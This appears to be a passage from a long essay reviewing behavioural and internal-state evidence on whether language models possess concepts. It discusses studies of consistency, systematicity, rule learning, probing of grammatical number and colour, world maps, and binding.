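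Some errors may also have causes unrelated to a model's grasp of the concept. A tone-deaf person can know what a perfect fifth is but be unable to sing one. Similarly, GPT-4o may have struggled to rhyme because it processed text as tokens, which don't necessarily show how a word sounds. This explanation doesn't apply to the game theory tasks, where the models had to say, for instance, whether one strategy was always better than another.

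The largest gap in the study is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They only give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition is doubtful evidence of understanding even in people. This is a fair objection to the claim that only machines fail in this way, but it doesn't explain away the errors, and the blogger doubts that people would make as many.

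A further test checked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken interpretation of a concept or no single interpretation. A model first produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems before answering, did so in under 2 percent. A person who mistakenly believes that haikus have an eight-syllable line will still accept her own poems as haikus. GPT-4o's contradictions are harder to describe as a mistaken belief, and they make it less clear that one reusable element produced both of its answers.

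### Tests on models from 2026

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closest to a retest. It repeated the check for self-contradiction with new tasks and 491 other concepts, on ten models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. The models did worse on a more roundabout task, in which a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to answer it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, though from small samples. The score doesn't show whether a model failed by answering badly or by leaving a correct option in the question.

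The test can reveal that a model has no stable use of a concept, but a good score doesn't show that its use is correct. In a medical part of the study, the more consistent models tended to repeat more errors from a list of errors confirmed by doctors. This held across models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors about it. Mancoridis and Hitzig add that some models may tend to say yes, which would make them look consistent.

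Other studies from 2026 find gaps between different uses of the same knowledge, and the size of the gap varies a great deal:

| Study | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) | Judged definitions of technical terms, some of them falsified | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, accepted 74.6 percent of the correct definitions; GPT-5.2 accepted as few as 16.3 percent in one setting |
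| *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) | Judged whether answers were acceptable, and also listed the acceptable answers | With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 was 26 points worse at listing than at judging on one kind of task, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 8 points worse |
| *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) | Recognized characters' mental states, and also answered questions that depended on them | On one test, a Llama model scored 99.4 percent for recognition and 27.5 percent for application |

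The result for definitions seems inconsistent with the 94.2 percent from 2025, but writing a correct definition is a different task from accepting someone else's. The models were much better at rejecting falsified definitions than at accepting correct ones, so they may have applied too strict a standard. When the researchers let the models reason before answering, the gap between judging and listing on that kind of task disappeared for GPT-5.1 and nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that the models had the relevant information but had not used it. The Llama result matters because it involves BELIEF, or a concept close to it, which Davidson thought every thinker must have. But on a second test the gap ranged from zero to about 8 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at recognition. A general inability to apply concepts would not produce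 such mixed results.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used puzzles instead of definitions. They built 1,600 puzzles around 16 concepts, such as SAME and DIFFERENT, INSIDE and OUTSIDE, and COUNT. Each puzzle shows three coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to ten new grids. The models received the grids as rows of text. The puzzles were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data.

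The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63.5 percent of the grids. It did best on CENTER, at 83 percent, and worst on COUNT, at 33 percent, and SAME and DIFFERENT, at 36 percent. It got at least one grid right in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. If every grid had the same independent chance of success, a model with this average would complete all ten in about 1 percent of puzzles, so Qwen had evidently found something like the rule in many of them. Its failures on the remaining grids could come from a wrong rule or from errors in applying the right one. An answer counted only if every cell was right, and a solver that had the right rule but made an error on one grid in ten would complete a whole puzzle only about a third of the time. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, none of them among the strongest of 2026, so their results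 are weak evidence about what the leading systems can do.

### Combinations held back from training

Researchers often test for the recombination that the generality constraint requires by training a network on an artificial language with certain combinations left out, then checking whether it can handle them.

These tests go back to a challenge that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This is easy to explain if thoughts are made of symbols. A mind that represents the first sentence as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*) has a three-place relation and three terms to fill it, so it can also form *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*). A neural network need not represent Ann, Bill or the introducing as separate parts, so it could in principle learn one sentence and not the other. Something else then has to explain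 why thinkers are systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) emphasize in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically. They accepted that it could implement a system of symbols, as a brain presumably does if they are right. They objected that networks don't explain why no mind has only half of the pattern. Paul Smolensky, one of their chief opponents, agreed that a network needs extra machinery for this and proposed a way to bind each item to its role.

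Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced in *Nature* in 2023 that they had met the challenge. They trained a small network of the same general type as a language model on many tiny artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions for rearranging or repeating discs. The network received a few examples from a new language in a single input, followed by a query. Suppose that the examples are these:

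| Phrase | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | blue |
| kiki | green |
| dax blicket | red red red |
| fep blicket | blue blue blue |
| kiki blicket | (query) |

The right answer is three green discs. The network has seen "kiki" only on its own in this language, so it must work out what "blicket" does and apply that to "kiki". People can do this without special training. Lake and Baroni found that their best networks also did it well, and they reported perfect systematicity for one version. GPT-4 scored 58 percent on their task, but that result is now out of date.

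Goodale and Mascarenhas reran the network that had been called perfectly systematic, with the same examples but different queries. Of 100 new queries, it answered 51 correctly for every pairing of words with colours, 24 for only some pairings, and 25 for none. One query it often got wrong differs by a single word from one it had passed. In English, the passed query amounts to "green surround green after green thrice", where "green" is the held-out colour. Changing the first word gives "red surround green after green thrice", which should produce three green discs and then red, green, red. The network gave this answer for only 46 percent of the pairings. The original query was also easier to pass, because its answer is six green discs however one groups the words.

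Details that should make no difference changed the results. For the same query, the network was right 62 percent of the time if the held-out colour was green and 16 percent of the time if it was yellow. It had trained on rules that produce two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or even copy a disc once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules that produce four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had seen rules for three and five.

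A child who could repeat a word three times and five times but not four would puzzle psychologists. The results show that Lake and Baroni declared success too early, and that a test with only a few queries can make a network look far more systematic than it is. But Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give the new queries to people, who would probably make some mistakes with the longer ones. They also conclude that current networks without specially built structure don't even behave systematically, which is too broad a claim because they tested only one small network from 2023 and variants of it. The network was trained only on coloured discs, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a language model trained on trillions of words.

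The demand for an explanation also has limited bearing on whether a system has concepts. The generality constraint is a condition on what a thinker can do, and the thinker's design doesn't have to guarantee that ability. If training had made a network able to think all the combinations, the network would meet the constraint, even if another network with the same design might not have. Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about why all human minds are systematic would remain, but it concerns humans rather than networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas also acknowledge that a system of symbols could be designed with arbitrary gaps in what it can combine. They reply that such a system would be more complicated than one without gaps, but a defender of networks could say that storing separate sentences is likewise an inefficient way to predict text.

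The failures matter on any account that requires free recombination. A network that can repeat a disc when it is green but not when it is yellow hasn't separated the rule from the things it applies to. A gap at four would still be a problem on Elisabeth Camp's more lenient account, which requires many of the possible combinations but not all. Only studies of internal states can settle whether large language models do any better because they have learned to bind items to roles.

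### Learning logical rules

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested ready-made language models on a task that psychologists had designed for people. A participant sees a few objects that differ in size, colour and shape, guesses which ones are "wudsy", and then learns the right answers. After 25 sets, the participant may have worked out that "wudsy" means, say, "blue or small". Of the 112 rules, 34 used only words like "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 compared objects within a set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object". People saw pictures, while the models read phrases such as "medium blue rectangle".

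On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7 percent of the time for the simpler rules, compared with 93.2 percent for people. For the comparative rules, people scored 79.2 percent, GPT-4 73.7 percent and Gemma-7B, a small Google model, 78.4 percent. These models are now out of date, but their success is still relevant because no one had built logical symbols into them or trained them specially for the task. Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier theory, a program that starts with logical symbols and searches for the most probable rule.

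GPT-4 could classify most of the objects correctly without finding the rule. For the simpler rules, when the researchers asked it to state the rule it was using, its answers matched 96.3 percent of its own classifications, so they seem to describe what it was doing. But after the last set, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44 percent of the simpler rules and none of the comparative ones.

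| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Labels that GPT-4's rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle | 100 percent |
| If it is a circle, it is blue | Rectangle or triangle | 93 percent |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or small rectangle | 70 percent |
| Circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71 percent |

The rule for "circle or blue" is clumsy but correct. In the last row, GPT-4 apparently listed some of the positive examples, whereas a person might look for a single idea, EXCLUSIVE OR. The program with built-in symbols found an equivalent rule for 82 percent of the simpler rules. We don't know how people would compare, because the psychologists who first ran the task found people's descriptions too vague to analyse. GPT-4 did combine AND, OR and NOT in new ways, which is good evidence that it can recombine concepts flexibly,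 but its errors suggest that it has fewer logical concepts than its accuracy would lead us to expect. These errors are nearly the reverse of potemkin failures, in which a model states the right rule and then doesn't follow it.

In all these rules, "blue" could be replaced with a nonsense word, and a model could still solve the task just by tracking which objects had the same label. The results therefore bear on whether models have the concepts OR and NOT, but not on whether they have RED and BLUE.

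### Proofs about numbers

The best behavioural evidence about PRIME NUMBER comes from mathematical proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One was in number theory and asked for every pair of positive whole numbers for which a certain greatest common divisor eventually stops changing. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open problems, but AlphaProof is a useful case because it worked only with written symbols. People translated the problems into a formal language by hand, AlphaProof wrote its proofs in that language, and a computer program checked that every step followed. Nobody can prove a statement about infinitely many numbers by remembering cases. A system that finds such proofs uses PRIME NUMBER, or concepts that depend on it, in long chains of correct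 inference, which is most of what a functional-role account requires. In the case of the Riemann proof, Pagano's guidance makes it harder to say how much of the reasoning was the system's own. That system was probably not text-only either, since Google's published Gemini models take images, audio and video, though it is not clear what kinds of data it had learned from. Pictures are unlikely to have supplied the steps of a proof in number theory, but so far this is evidence about what AI systems can do with PRIME NUMBER, and only indirect evidence about text-only systems.

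## Evidence from the internal states of language models

A system could prove theorems about prime numbers using a reusable concept PRIME NUMBER or a large collection of separate tricks, and its proofs might look the same either way. Researchers therefore also study the numbers that networks compute internally. They can record all of a network's activity, which nobody can do with a brain, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent, if anything.

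### When an internal state represents something

People in machine learning often call any list of numbers inside a network a representation. *Use and usability* (2026) describes this as the least restrictive concept of representation, under which a state represents whatever it carries information about, even if nothing uses that information. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A language model would represent a great many things in this sense, but we would learn little about its concepts from that.

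In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding sets out stricter criteria, which many philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding includes the last criterion because researchers want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb, but this explains the failure only if a pattern in the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

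Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the requirements of information and use but drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can use a map that is wrong about everything else. So a map's accuracy alone doesn't explain whether a driver finds her way. That seems right, but we can call the second map wrong only because maps can misrepresent. The example therefore gives no reason to count a state that could never be wrong as a representation. The possibility of error matters even more for concepts, since Davidson and the defenders of discrimination accounts both require it.

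### The example of grammatical number

A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To do this reliably, it must track whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) investigated how this works in BERT, an early Google language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a sentence.

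They began with a probe. At each layer BERT has a list of 768 numbers for each token, **r**. The probe consists of 768 weights, **θ**, and a constant, *b*, and it estimates the probability that a word is singular:

P(singular) = σ(**θ** · **r** + *b*)

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Lasri and colleagues trained the probe on words they knew to be singular or plural. For visible nouns and verbs, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about which they were at every layer. For a hidden verb, the probe could extract no information at the start, because the same marker replaces every hidden word. The information appeared over the next few layers, as BERT drew on the rest of the sentence.

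BERT might carry this information without using it, so they next tried to erase it. They subtracted from **r** the part that lies in the direction of **θ**:

**r**′ = **r** − ((**θ** · **r**) / (**θ** · **θ**)) **θ**

If the lists had only two numbers, with **r** = (3, 4) and **θ** = (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4), which removes the number the probe relied on and leaves the other unchanged. The researchers then trained a new probe and subtracted again, until no probe of this kind could recover anything. BERT became worse at choosing the verb, in proportion to the information lost. Erasing the noun's grammatical number did harm only up to the eighth layer, while erasing the hidden verb's did harm only after the ninth. By then the information had evidently moved from the noun to the verb. Blocking attention from the verb to the noun lowered accuracy by only about 10 percent, while blocking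 attention from every word to the noun lowered it by up to 40 percent, which shows that much of the information travelled through other words.

Erasing a noun's number in the direction learned from verbs did no harm, which suggests that the erasures didn't just damage BERT in general. The result also suggests that BERT stores number separately for nouns and verbs, so it may have no single element PLURAL that it reuses for both.

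Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a model's mistake comes from misrepresentation. Researchers find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly chooses a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" from the model's state, they shift the state until the probe reads "singular", without changing anything else. If the model now chooses the singular verb, its mistake probably came from misrepresenting the noun. Lasri and colleagues used erasure but did not try to correct errors this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes a similar case, in which a network that judges whether two inputs are the same answers wrongly because it represents different inputs as the same. Even a successful correction would not establish that the state is supposed to match the noun. Millière and Buckner say that a theory of content, such as one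 based on functions acquired in training, has to supply that standard.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this, since a noun's grammatical number is a fact about language. They would object only to the claim that a model represents the things that language describes.

### Colour words

RED is a natural place to look for such representations because scientists have measured how alike colours look to people. The CIELAB system gives every colour three coordinates, chosen so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour terms to BERT and two similar models. The distances between the resulting vectors matched the distances in CIELAB to a modest but statistically significant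 extent. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), researchers have since reported related findings for other language models. However, *Color Me Correctly* (2025), which aims to improve image generators, found that eleven basic colour terms clustered by hue but that the distances between them correlated only weakly with perceived differences.

In October 2026, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo published the most detailed results, in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave thousands of colour descriptions to five text-only models and one that also takes images. They scored how well the distances between a model's vectors matched the distances between the colours in the CIELAB colour space, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for none. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at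 their best layer and between 0.08 and 0.17 at their last. At the best layer, descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", scored 0.07 to 0.10.

In three of the five models, the best match on these samples came at the start of processing, before attention had combined any words. Most of the match therefore seems to lie in the stored vectors for words like "red" and "orange", and later processing weakens it. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people talk about colours rather than how colours look.

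Using the sixth layer of the model Mistral-7B, a probe could still sort descriptions into warm and cool colours with 96.7 percent accuracy. But many of the descriptions contain a colour word, so a probe could score well just by learning that "blue" goes with cool and "red" with warm. Loyola and colleagues argue that probes do best at the layers whose geometry best fits CIELAB. This held in some cases, but only 12.5 percent of the 120 correlations they computed were significant. They did not alter any of the models' states, so their results show that the models carry information about colour but not that the models use it.

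On a functional-role account, the experiments give only weak support for crediting the models with the concept RED, because they don't show that a model can use these distances to work anything out, as Shea's simulations would require. The results fit better with Chalmers's view that a thinker without senses could have RED in part, though the text-only models apparently represent the relations among colours only roughly.

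### Why matching distances are not enough

Even a near-perfect match would leave a problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has four internal states, A, B, C and D, at 0, 2, 5 and 7 on a line, and we take them to stand for red, orange, yellow and green. People have rated how different each pair of colours looks on a scale from 0 to 10. We rank the pairs from most to least alike, and tied pairs share a rank.

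| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Yellow and green | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Orange and yellow | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red and yellow | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Orange and green | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Red and green | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The rank correlation depends on the differences between the two ranks. Squaring these differences and adding them up gives 1, so for six pairs the correlation is approximately

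1 − (6 × 1) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 6/210 ≈ 0.97.

Now suppose that A stands for green, B for yellow, C for orange and D for red. The states for red and orange are now at 7 and 5, so they are still 2 apart. The other five distances are also unchanged, so the correlation is again 0.97. The distances therefore don't determine whether A represents red or green.

This works because the four states are arranged symmetrically. Real colours are less regular, and with enough of them one way of matching states to colours would normally fit best. Søgaard relies on this kind of irregularity. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study that matched the vectors of different languages without translations, and Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. He concludes that the models have at least "weak" reference, meaning that their states line up with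 other representations of the world, such as those of an image model. "Strong" reference would be to the world itself. Weak reference doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two representations can match each other perfectly and both be wrong about the world.

In a 2022 experiment that Yetman describes, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 percent of the time. The model scored 36 percent when they moved all the names to different codes but kept the relations among the colours the same, and 13 percent when they shuffled the names at random. Yetman reasonably takes this as evidence that the model had learned something about the structure of colours and had not just memorized codes. But the model adopted a false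 assignment of names to codes as readily as the true one, so the examples in the prompt, not the structure, determined which name went with which code.

### Features shared across languages

An internal state that becomes active for both "small" in English and "petit" in French is harder to describe as representing a word than one that becomes active only for "small". Anthropic reported states of this sort in 2025. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active, while other features determined the language of the answer. Replacing some of the shared features, for example swapping the one for opposites with one for synonyms, changed the answers accordingly in all three languages, which shows that the model uses these features. This is good evidence that the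 model has reusable elements, although it was probably not trained on text alone.

The evidence on colour is less impressive. Loyola and colleagues compared the distances among the same colours when people described them in different languages. In the text-only models, the distances matched across languages with scores of 0.60 to 0.71 at the start of processing and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. Some of the early agreement may come from pieces of words the languages share. Loyola and colleagues suggest that later layers make what the languages share more specific to each language.

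*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* tested whether concepts keep the same relations to one another when the surrounding text changes. The researchers measured the distances between concepts inside LLaMA3-70B, the model that found words for descriptions, and compared the distances under different prompts with those after 120 worked examples. The correlation was 0.80 with a single example and 0.97 with 24, although the examples differed between runs. A reusable element should show this kind of stability, but the prompts all had the same format, a list of descriptions with their words, so the stability might not carry over to a story or an argument.

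### Maps of the world and whether models use them

Some philosophers think that internal states can represent things in the way a map does. On this structural-correspondence account, the states represent the things partly because the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain become active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The cells thus form a kind of map. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this map to find the shortest way to a goal.

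Supporters of the account need a further condition, because correspondences are too easy to find. Williams divides this condition into two parts. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states. If slight differences in the colour of neurons happened to match some pattern in the world, they wouldn't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the correspondence must help to explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

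In the best-known study of maps inside language models, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read roughly where a landmark is and when an event happened from the internal activity of Llama-2 and Pythia models. Activity along some directions followed the order of events. These results show that the models' activity corresponds to places and times, but they don't show that the models use this correspondence.

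Other researchers have intervened on such states. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answers "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland, it adds a particular vector at certain layers. Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" moved it towards "Beijing", and adding it while the model was processing "Somalia" moved it towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but the result suggests that some models respond to relations between vectors. In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude in two other models. When they pushed the state for a city away from the city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in. Pushing it towards the true coordinates helped only slightly.

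Williams thinks this comes close to what the account requires but falls short in two ways. Like Butlin, he judges models that have learned only to predict text by whether their answers are probable, not by whether they are true. He imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. The answer "Warsaw" would then be false but still the most likely continuation, so a base model that gave it would have done what it was trained to do.

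The other gap is that Chen and colleagues considered only one correspondence. A model's states might match the layout of the world only because they match patterns in text, which match the world. To test which correspondence a model uses, Williams proposes changing the geometry of its states to fit either the world or the text more closely. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, Australia appears in text more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. If bringing the geometry closer to the facts improved the model's answers more than bringing it closer to the word pattern, that would be evidence that the model uses the correspondence with the world. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world in this way, but that researchers have yet to establish whether any do.

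His test would still not completely solve the mirror-image problem. A model could use a mirror-image map of the world and give all the same answers, as long as its links between the map and the names of cities were mirrored too. A position on the map would then stand for Tokyo largely because it is linked to the word "Tokyo". If so, a structural account needs social externalism to explain why the word refers to the city.

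The difficulty hardly arises in a world that consists only of rules and notation. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. Nearly all of its moves were legal. When Li and colleagues left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data, 99.98 percent of its moves were still legal. Researchers could use probes to read the state of the board from the network, and when they changed the network's state for one square, its next move fitted the altered board. Millière and Buckner regard this as perhaps the strongest evidence that a network can learn a world model from text. It also gives some reason to think that a system trained only on text could have the concept PRIME NUMBER, which likewise depends more on rules than on contact with things. But later work suggests that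 Othello-GPT relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb rather than on a single consistent picture of the board.

Another network learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan and predicted turns extremely well. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's internal map contained roads that do not exist, and that far fewer of its routes were valid once researchers forced it to detour. A discrimination account can treat the false roads as mistakes, but they are more worrying on a functional-role account, because a thinker with the concept of a street should be able to use it when plans change.

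### Keeping properties with the right objects

To have thoughts about things and their properties, a system needs more than representations of them. A model that reads "The barn is red and the towel is wet" might have states for BARN, TOWEL, RED and WET, but it would have the same four states after reading "The barn is wet and the towel is red." To distinguish the two sentences, it also has to connect each property with the right object, which researchers call binding.

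Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that sufficiently large language models do this with what they call binding vectors. In a simplified form, the model adds one vector, **b**₁, to its states for the barn and for red, and another, **b**₂, to its states for the towel and for wet:

**barn** + **b**₁, **red** + **b**₁, **towel** + **b**₂, **wet** + **b**₂

To answer a question about the barn, the model can find the property with the same added vector. The vectors **b**₁ and **b**₂ are not specific to barns or towels, so the same method would work for any objects. This answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because it lets a network combine separate parts without anyone building symbols into it. However, Vegner and colleagues point out that the subject and object could not change places in the sentences Feng and Steinhardt used. A person can live in a city, for example, but not the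 reverse. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a model that can represent "Jerry loves Paul" can also represent "Paul loves Jerry".

Millière and Buckner describe a network trained specifically to follow chains of assignments in short programs. If *a* is 7, *b* is *a* and *c* is *b*, the network has to trace *c* back to 7. At first it used shortcuts that depended on the content, but with more training it developed a general method that worked for any variables. There is also evidence of a general mechanism for syllogisms in ordinary language models, but what a model has learned about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false. People make similar mistakes, so this is not a reason to deny that the model has concepts.

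### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic behaviour, which is success with new combinations, from systematic representation, in which the system forms those combinations from the same reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinkers need systematic representation, but most tests measure only behaviour, and a system can pass them without representing the combinations systematically. Psychologists once thought certain animals showed signs of having the concept SAME because they could match a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair. Later experiments showed that some of these animals were responding to how varied each set was, without comparing the items in it.

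A network can also compute information that it fails to use. Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network on problems that each combined several hidden quantities. The network did well on familiar kinds of problem, and a probe could read the hidden quantities from its states. It failed on new combinations because it did not use the quantities it had evidently computed, and it succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received those quantities directly. From behaviour alone, they might have concluded that the first network had no systematic representations, and from the probe alone, that it had everything it needed.

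Evidence about a model's internal states matters more for some accounts of concepts than for others. Quilty-Dunn takes concepts to be stored symbols, so he needs evidence about representations, and binding vectors are the most relevant evidence so far. Camp describes concepts in terms of what a thinker can do, so for her a model's internal workings matter mainly as evidence that it could form combinations that nobody has tested. Followers of Davidson or Brandom will find this evidence least persuasive, because a probe could not find a history of dealing with the world or a commitment to other speakers inside a network.

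### From a decodable feature to a concept

Researchers often say that they have found a concept in a model when they have trained a probe to read a feature. Vegner and colleagues cite work showing that a probe can sometimes read a feature that has nothing to do with a network's task, even one that researchers added to the data at random. A probe may also pick up something that only resembles the feature. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, and found that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to recognize something else that true statements in the training set had in common. Their success on the original statements is therefore poor evidence that the model has the grasp of truth that Davidson required.

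A model's use of an internal state is not enough to make that state a concept either. The state of BERT that carries a noun's number guides the choice of a verb, but it may do nothing else. A concept should be available for many kinds of thought, combine freely with other concepts and play the right part in inference. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks against several of Fodor's criteria for concepts. The networks met some of the criteria but failed the ones about causality. More recent interventions, such as Anthropic's work on opposites, suggest that some later models do better on causality, at least for particular features.

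Convincing evidence that a model has the concept PRIME NUMBER would start with an internal state that is active for 7, 13 and "a number with exactly two divisors", but not for 15. Changing that state should change the model's conclusions in sensible ways, whether it is doing a sum, writing a proof or having an ordinary conversation. If the model mistakenly calls 91 prime, the state should be active for 91, and switching it off should correct the answer. The state should also switch off by itself once the model has divided 91 by 7.
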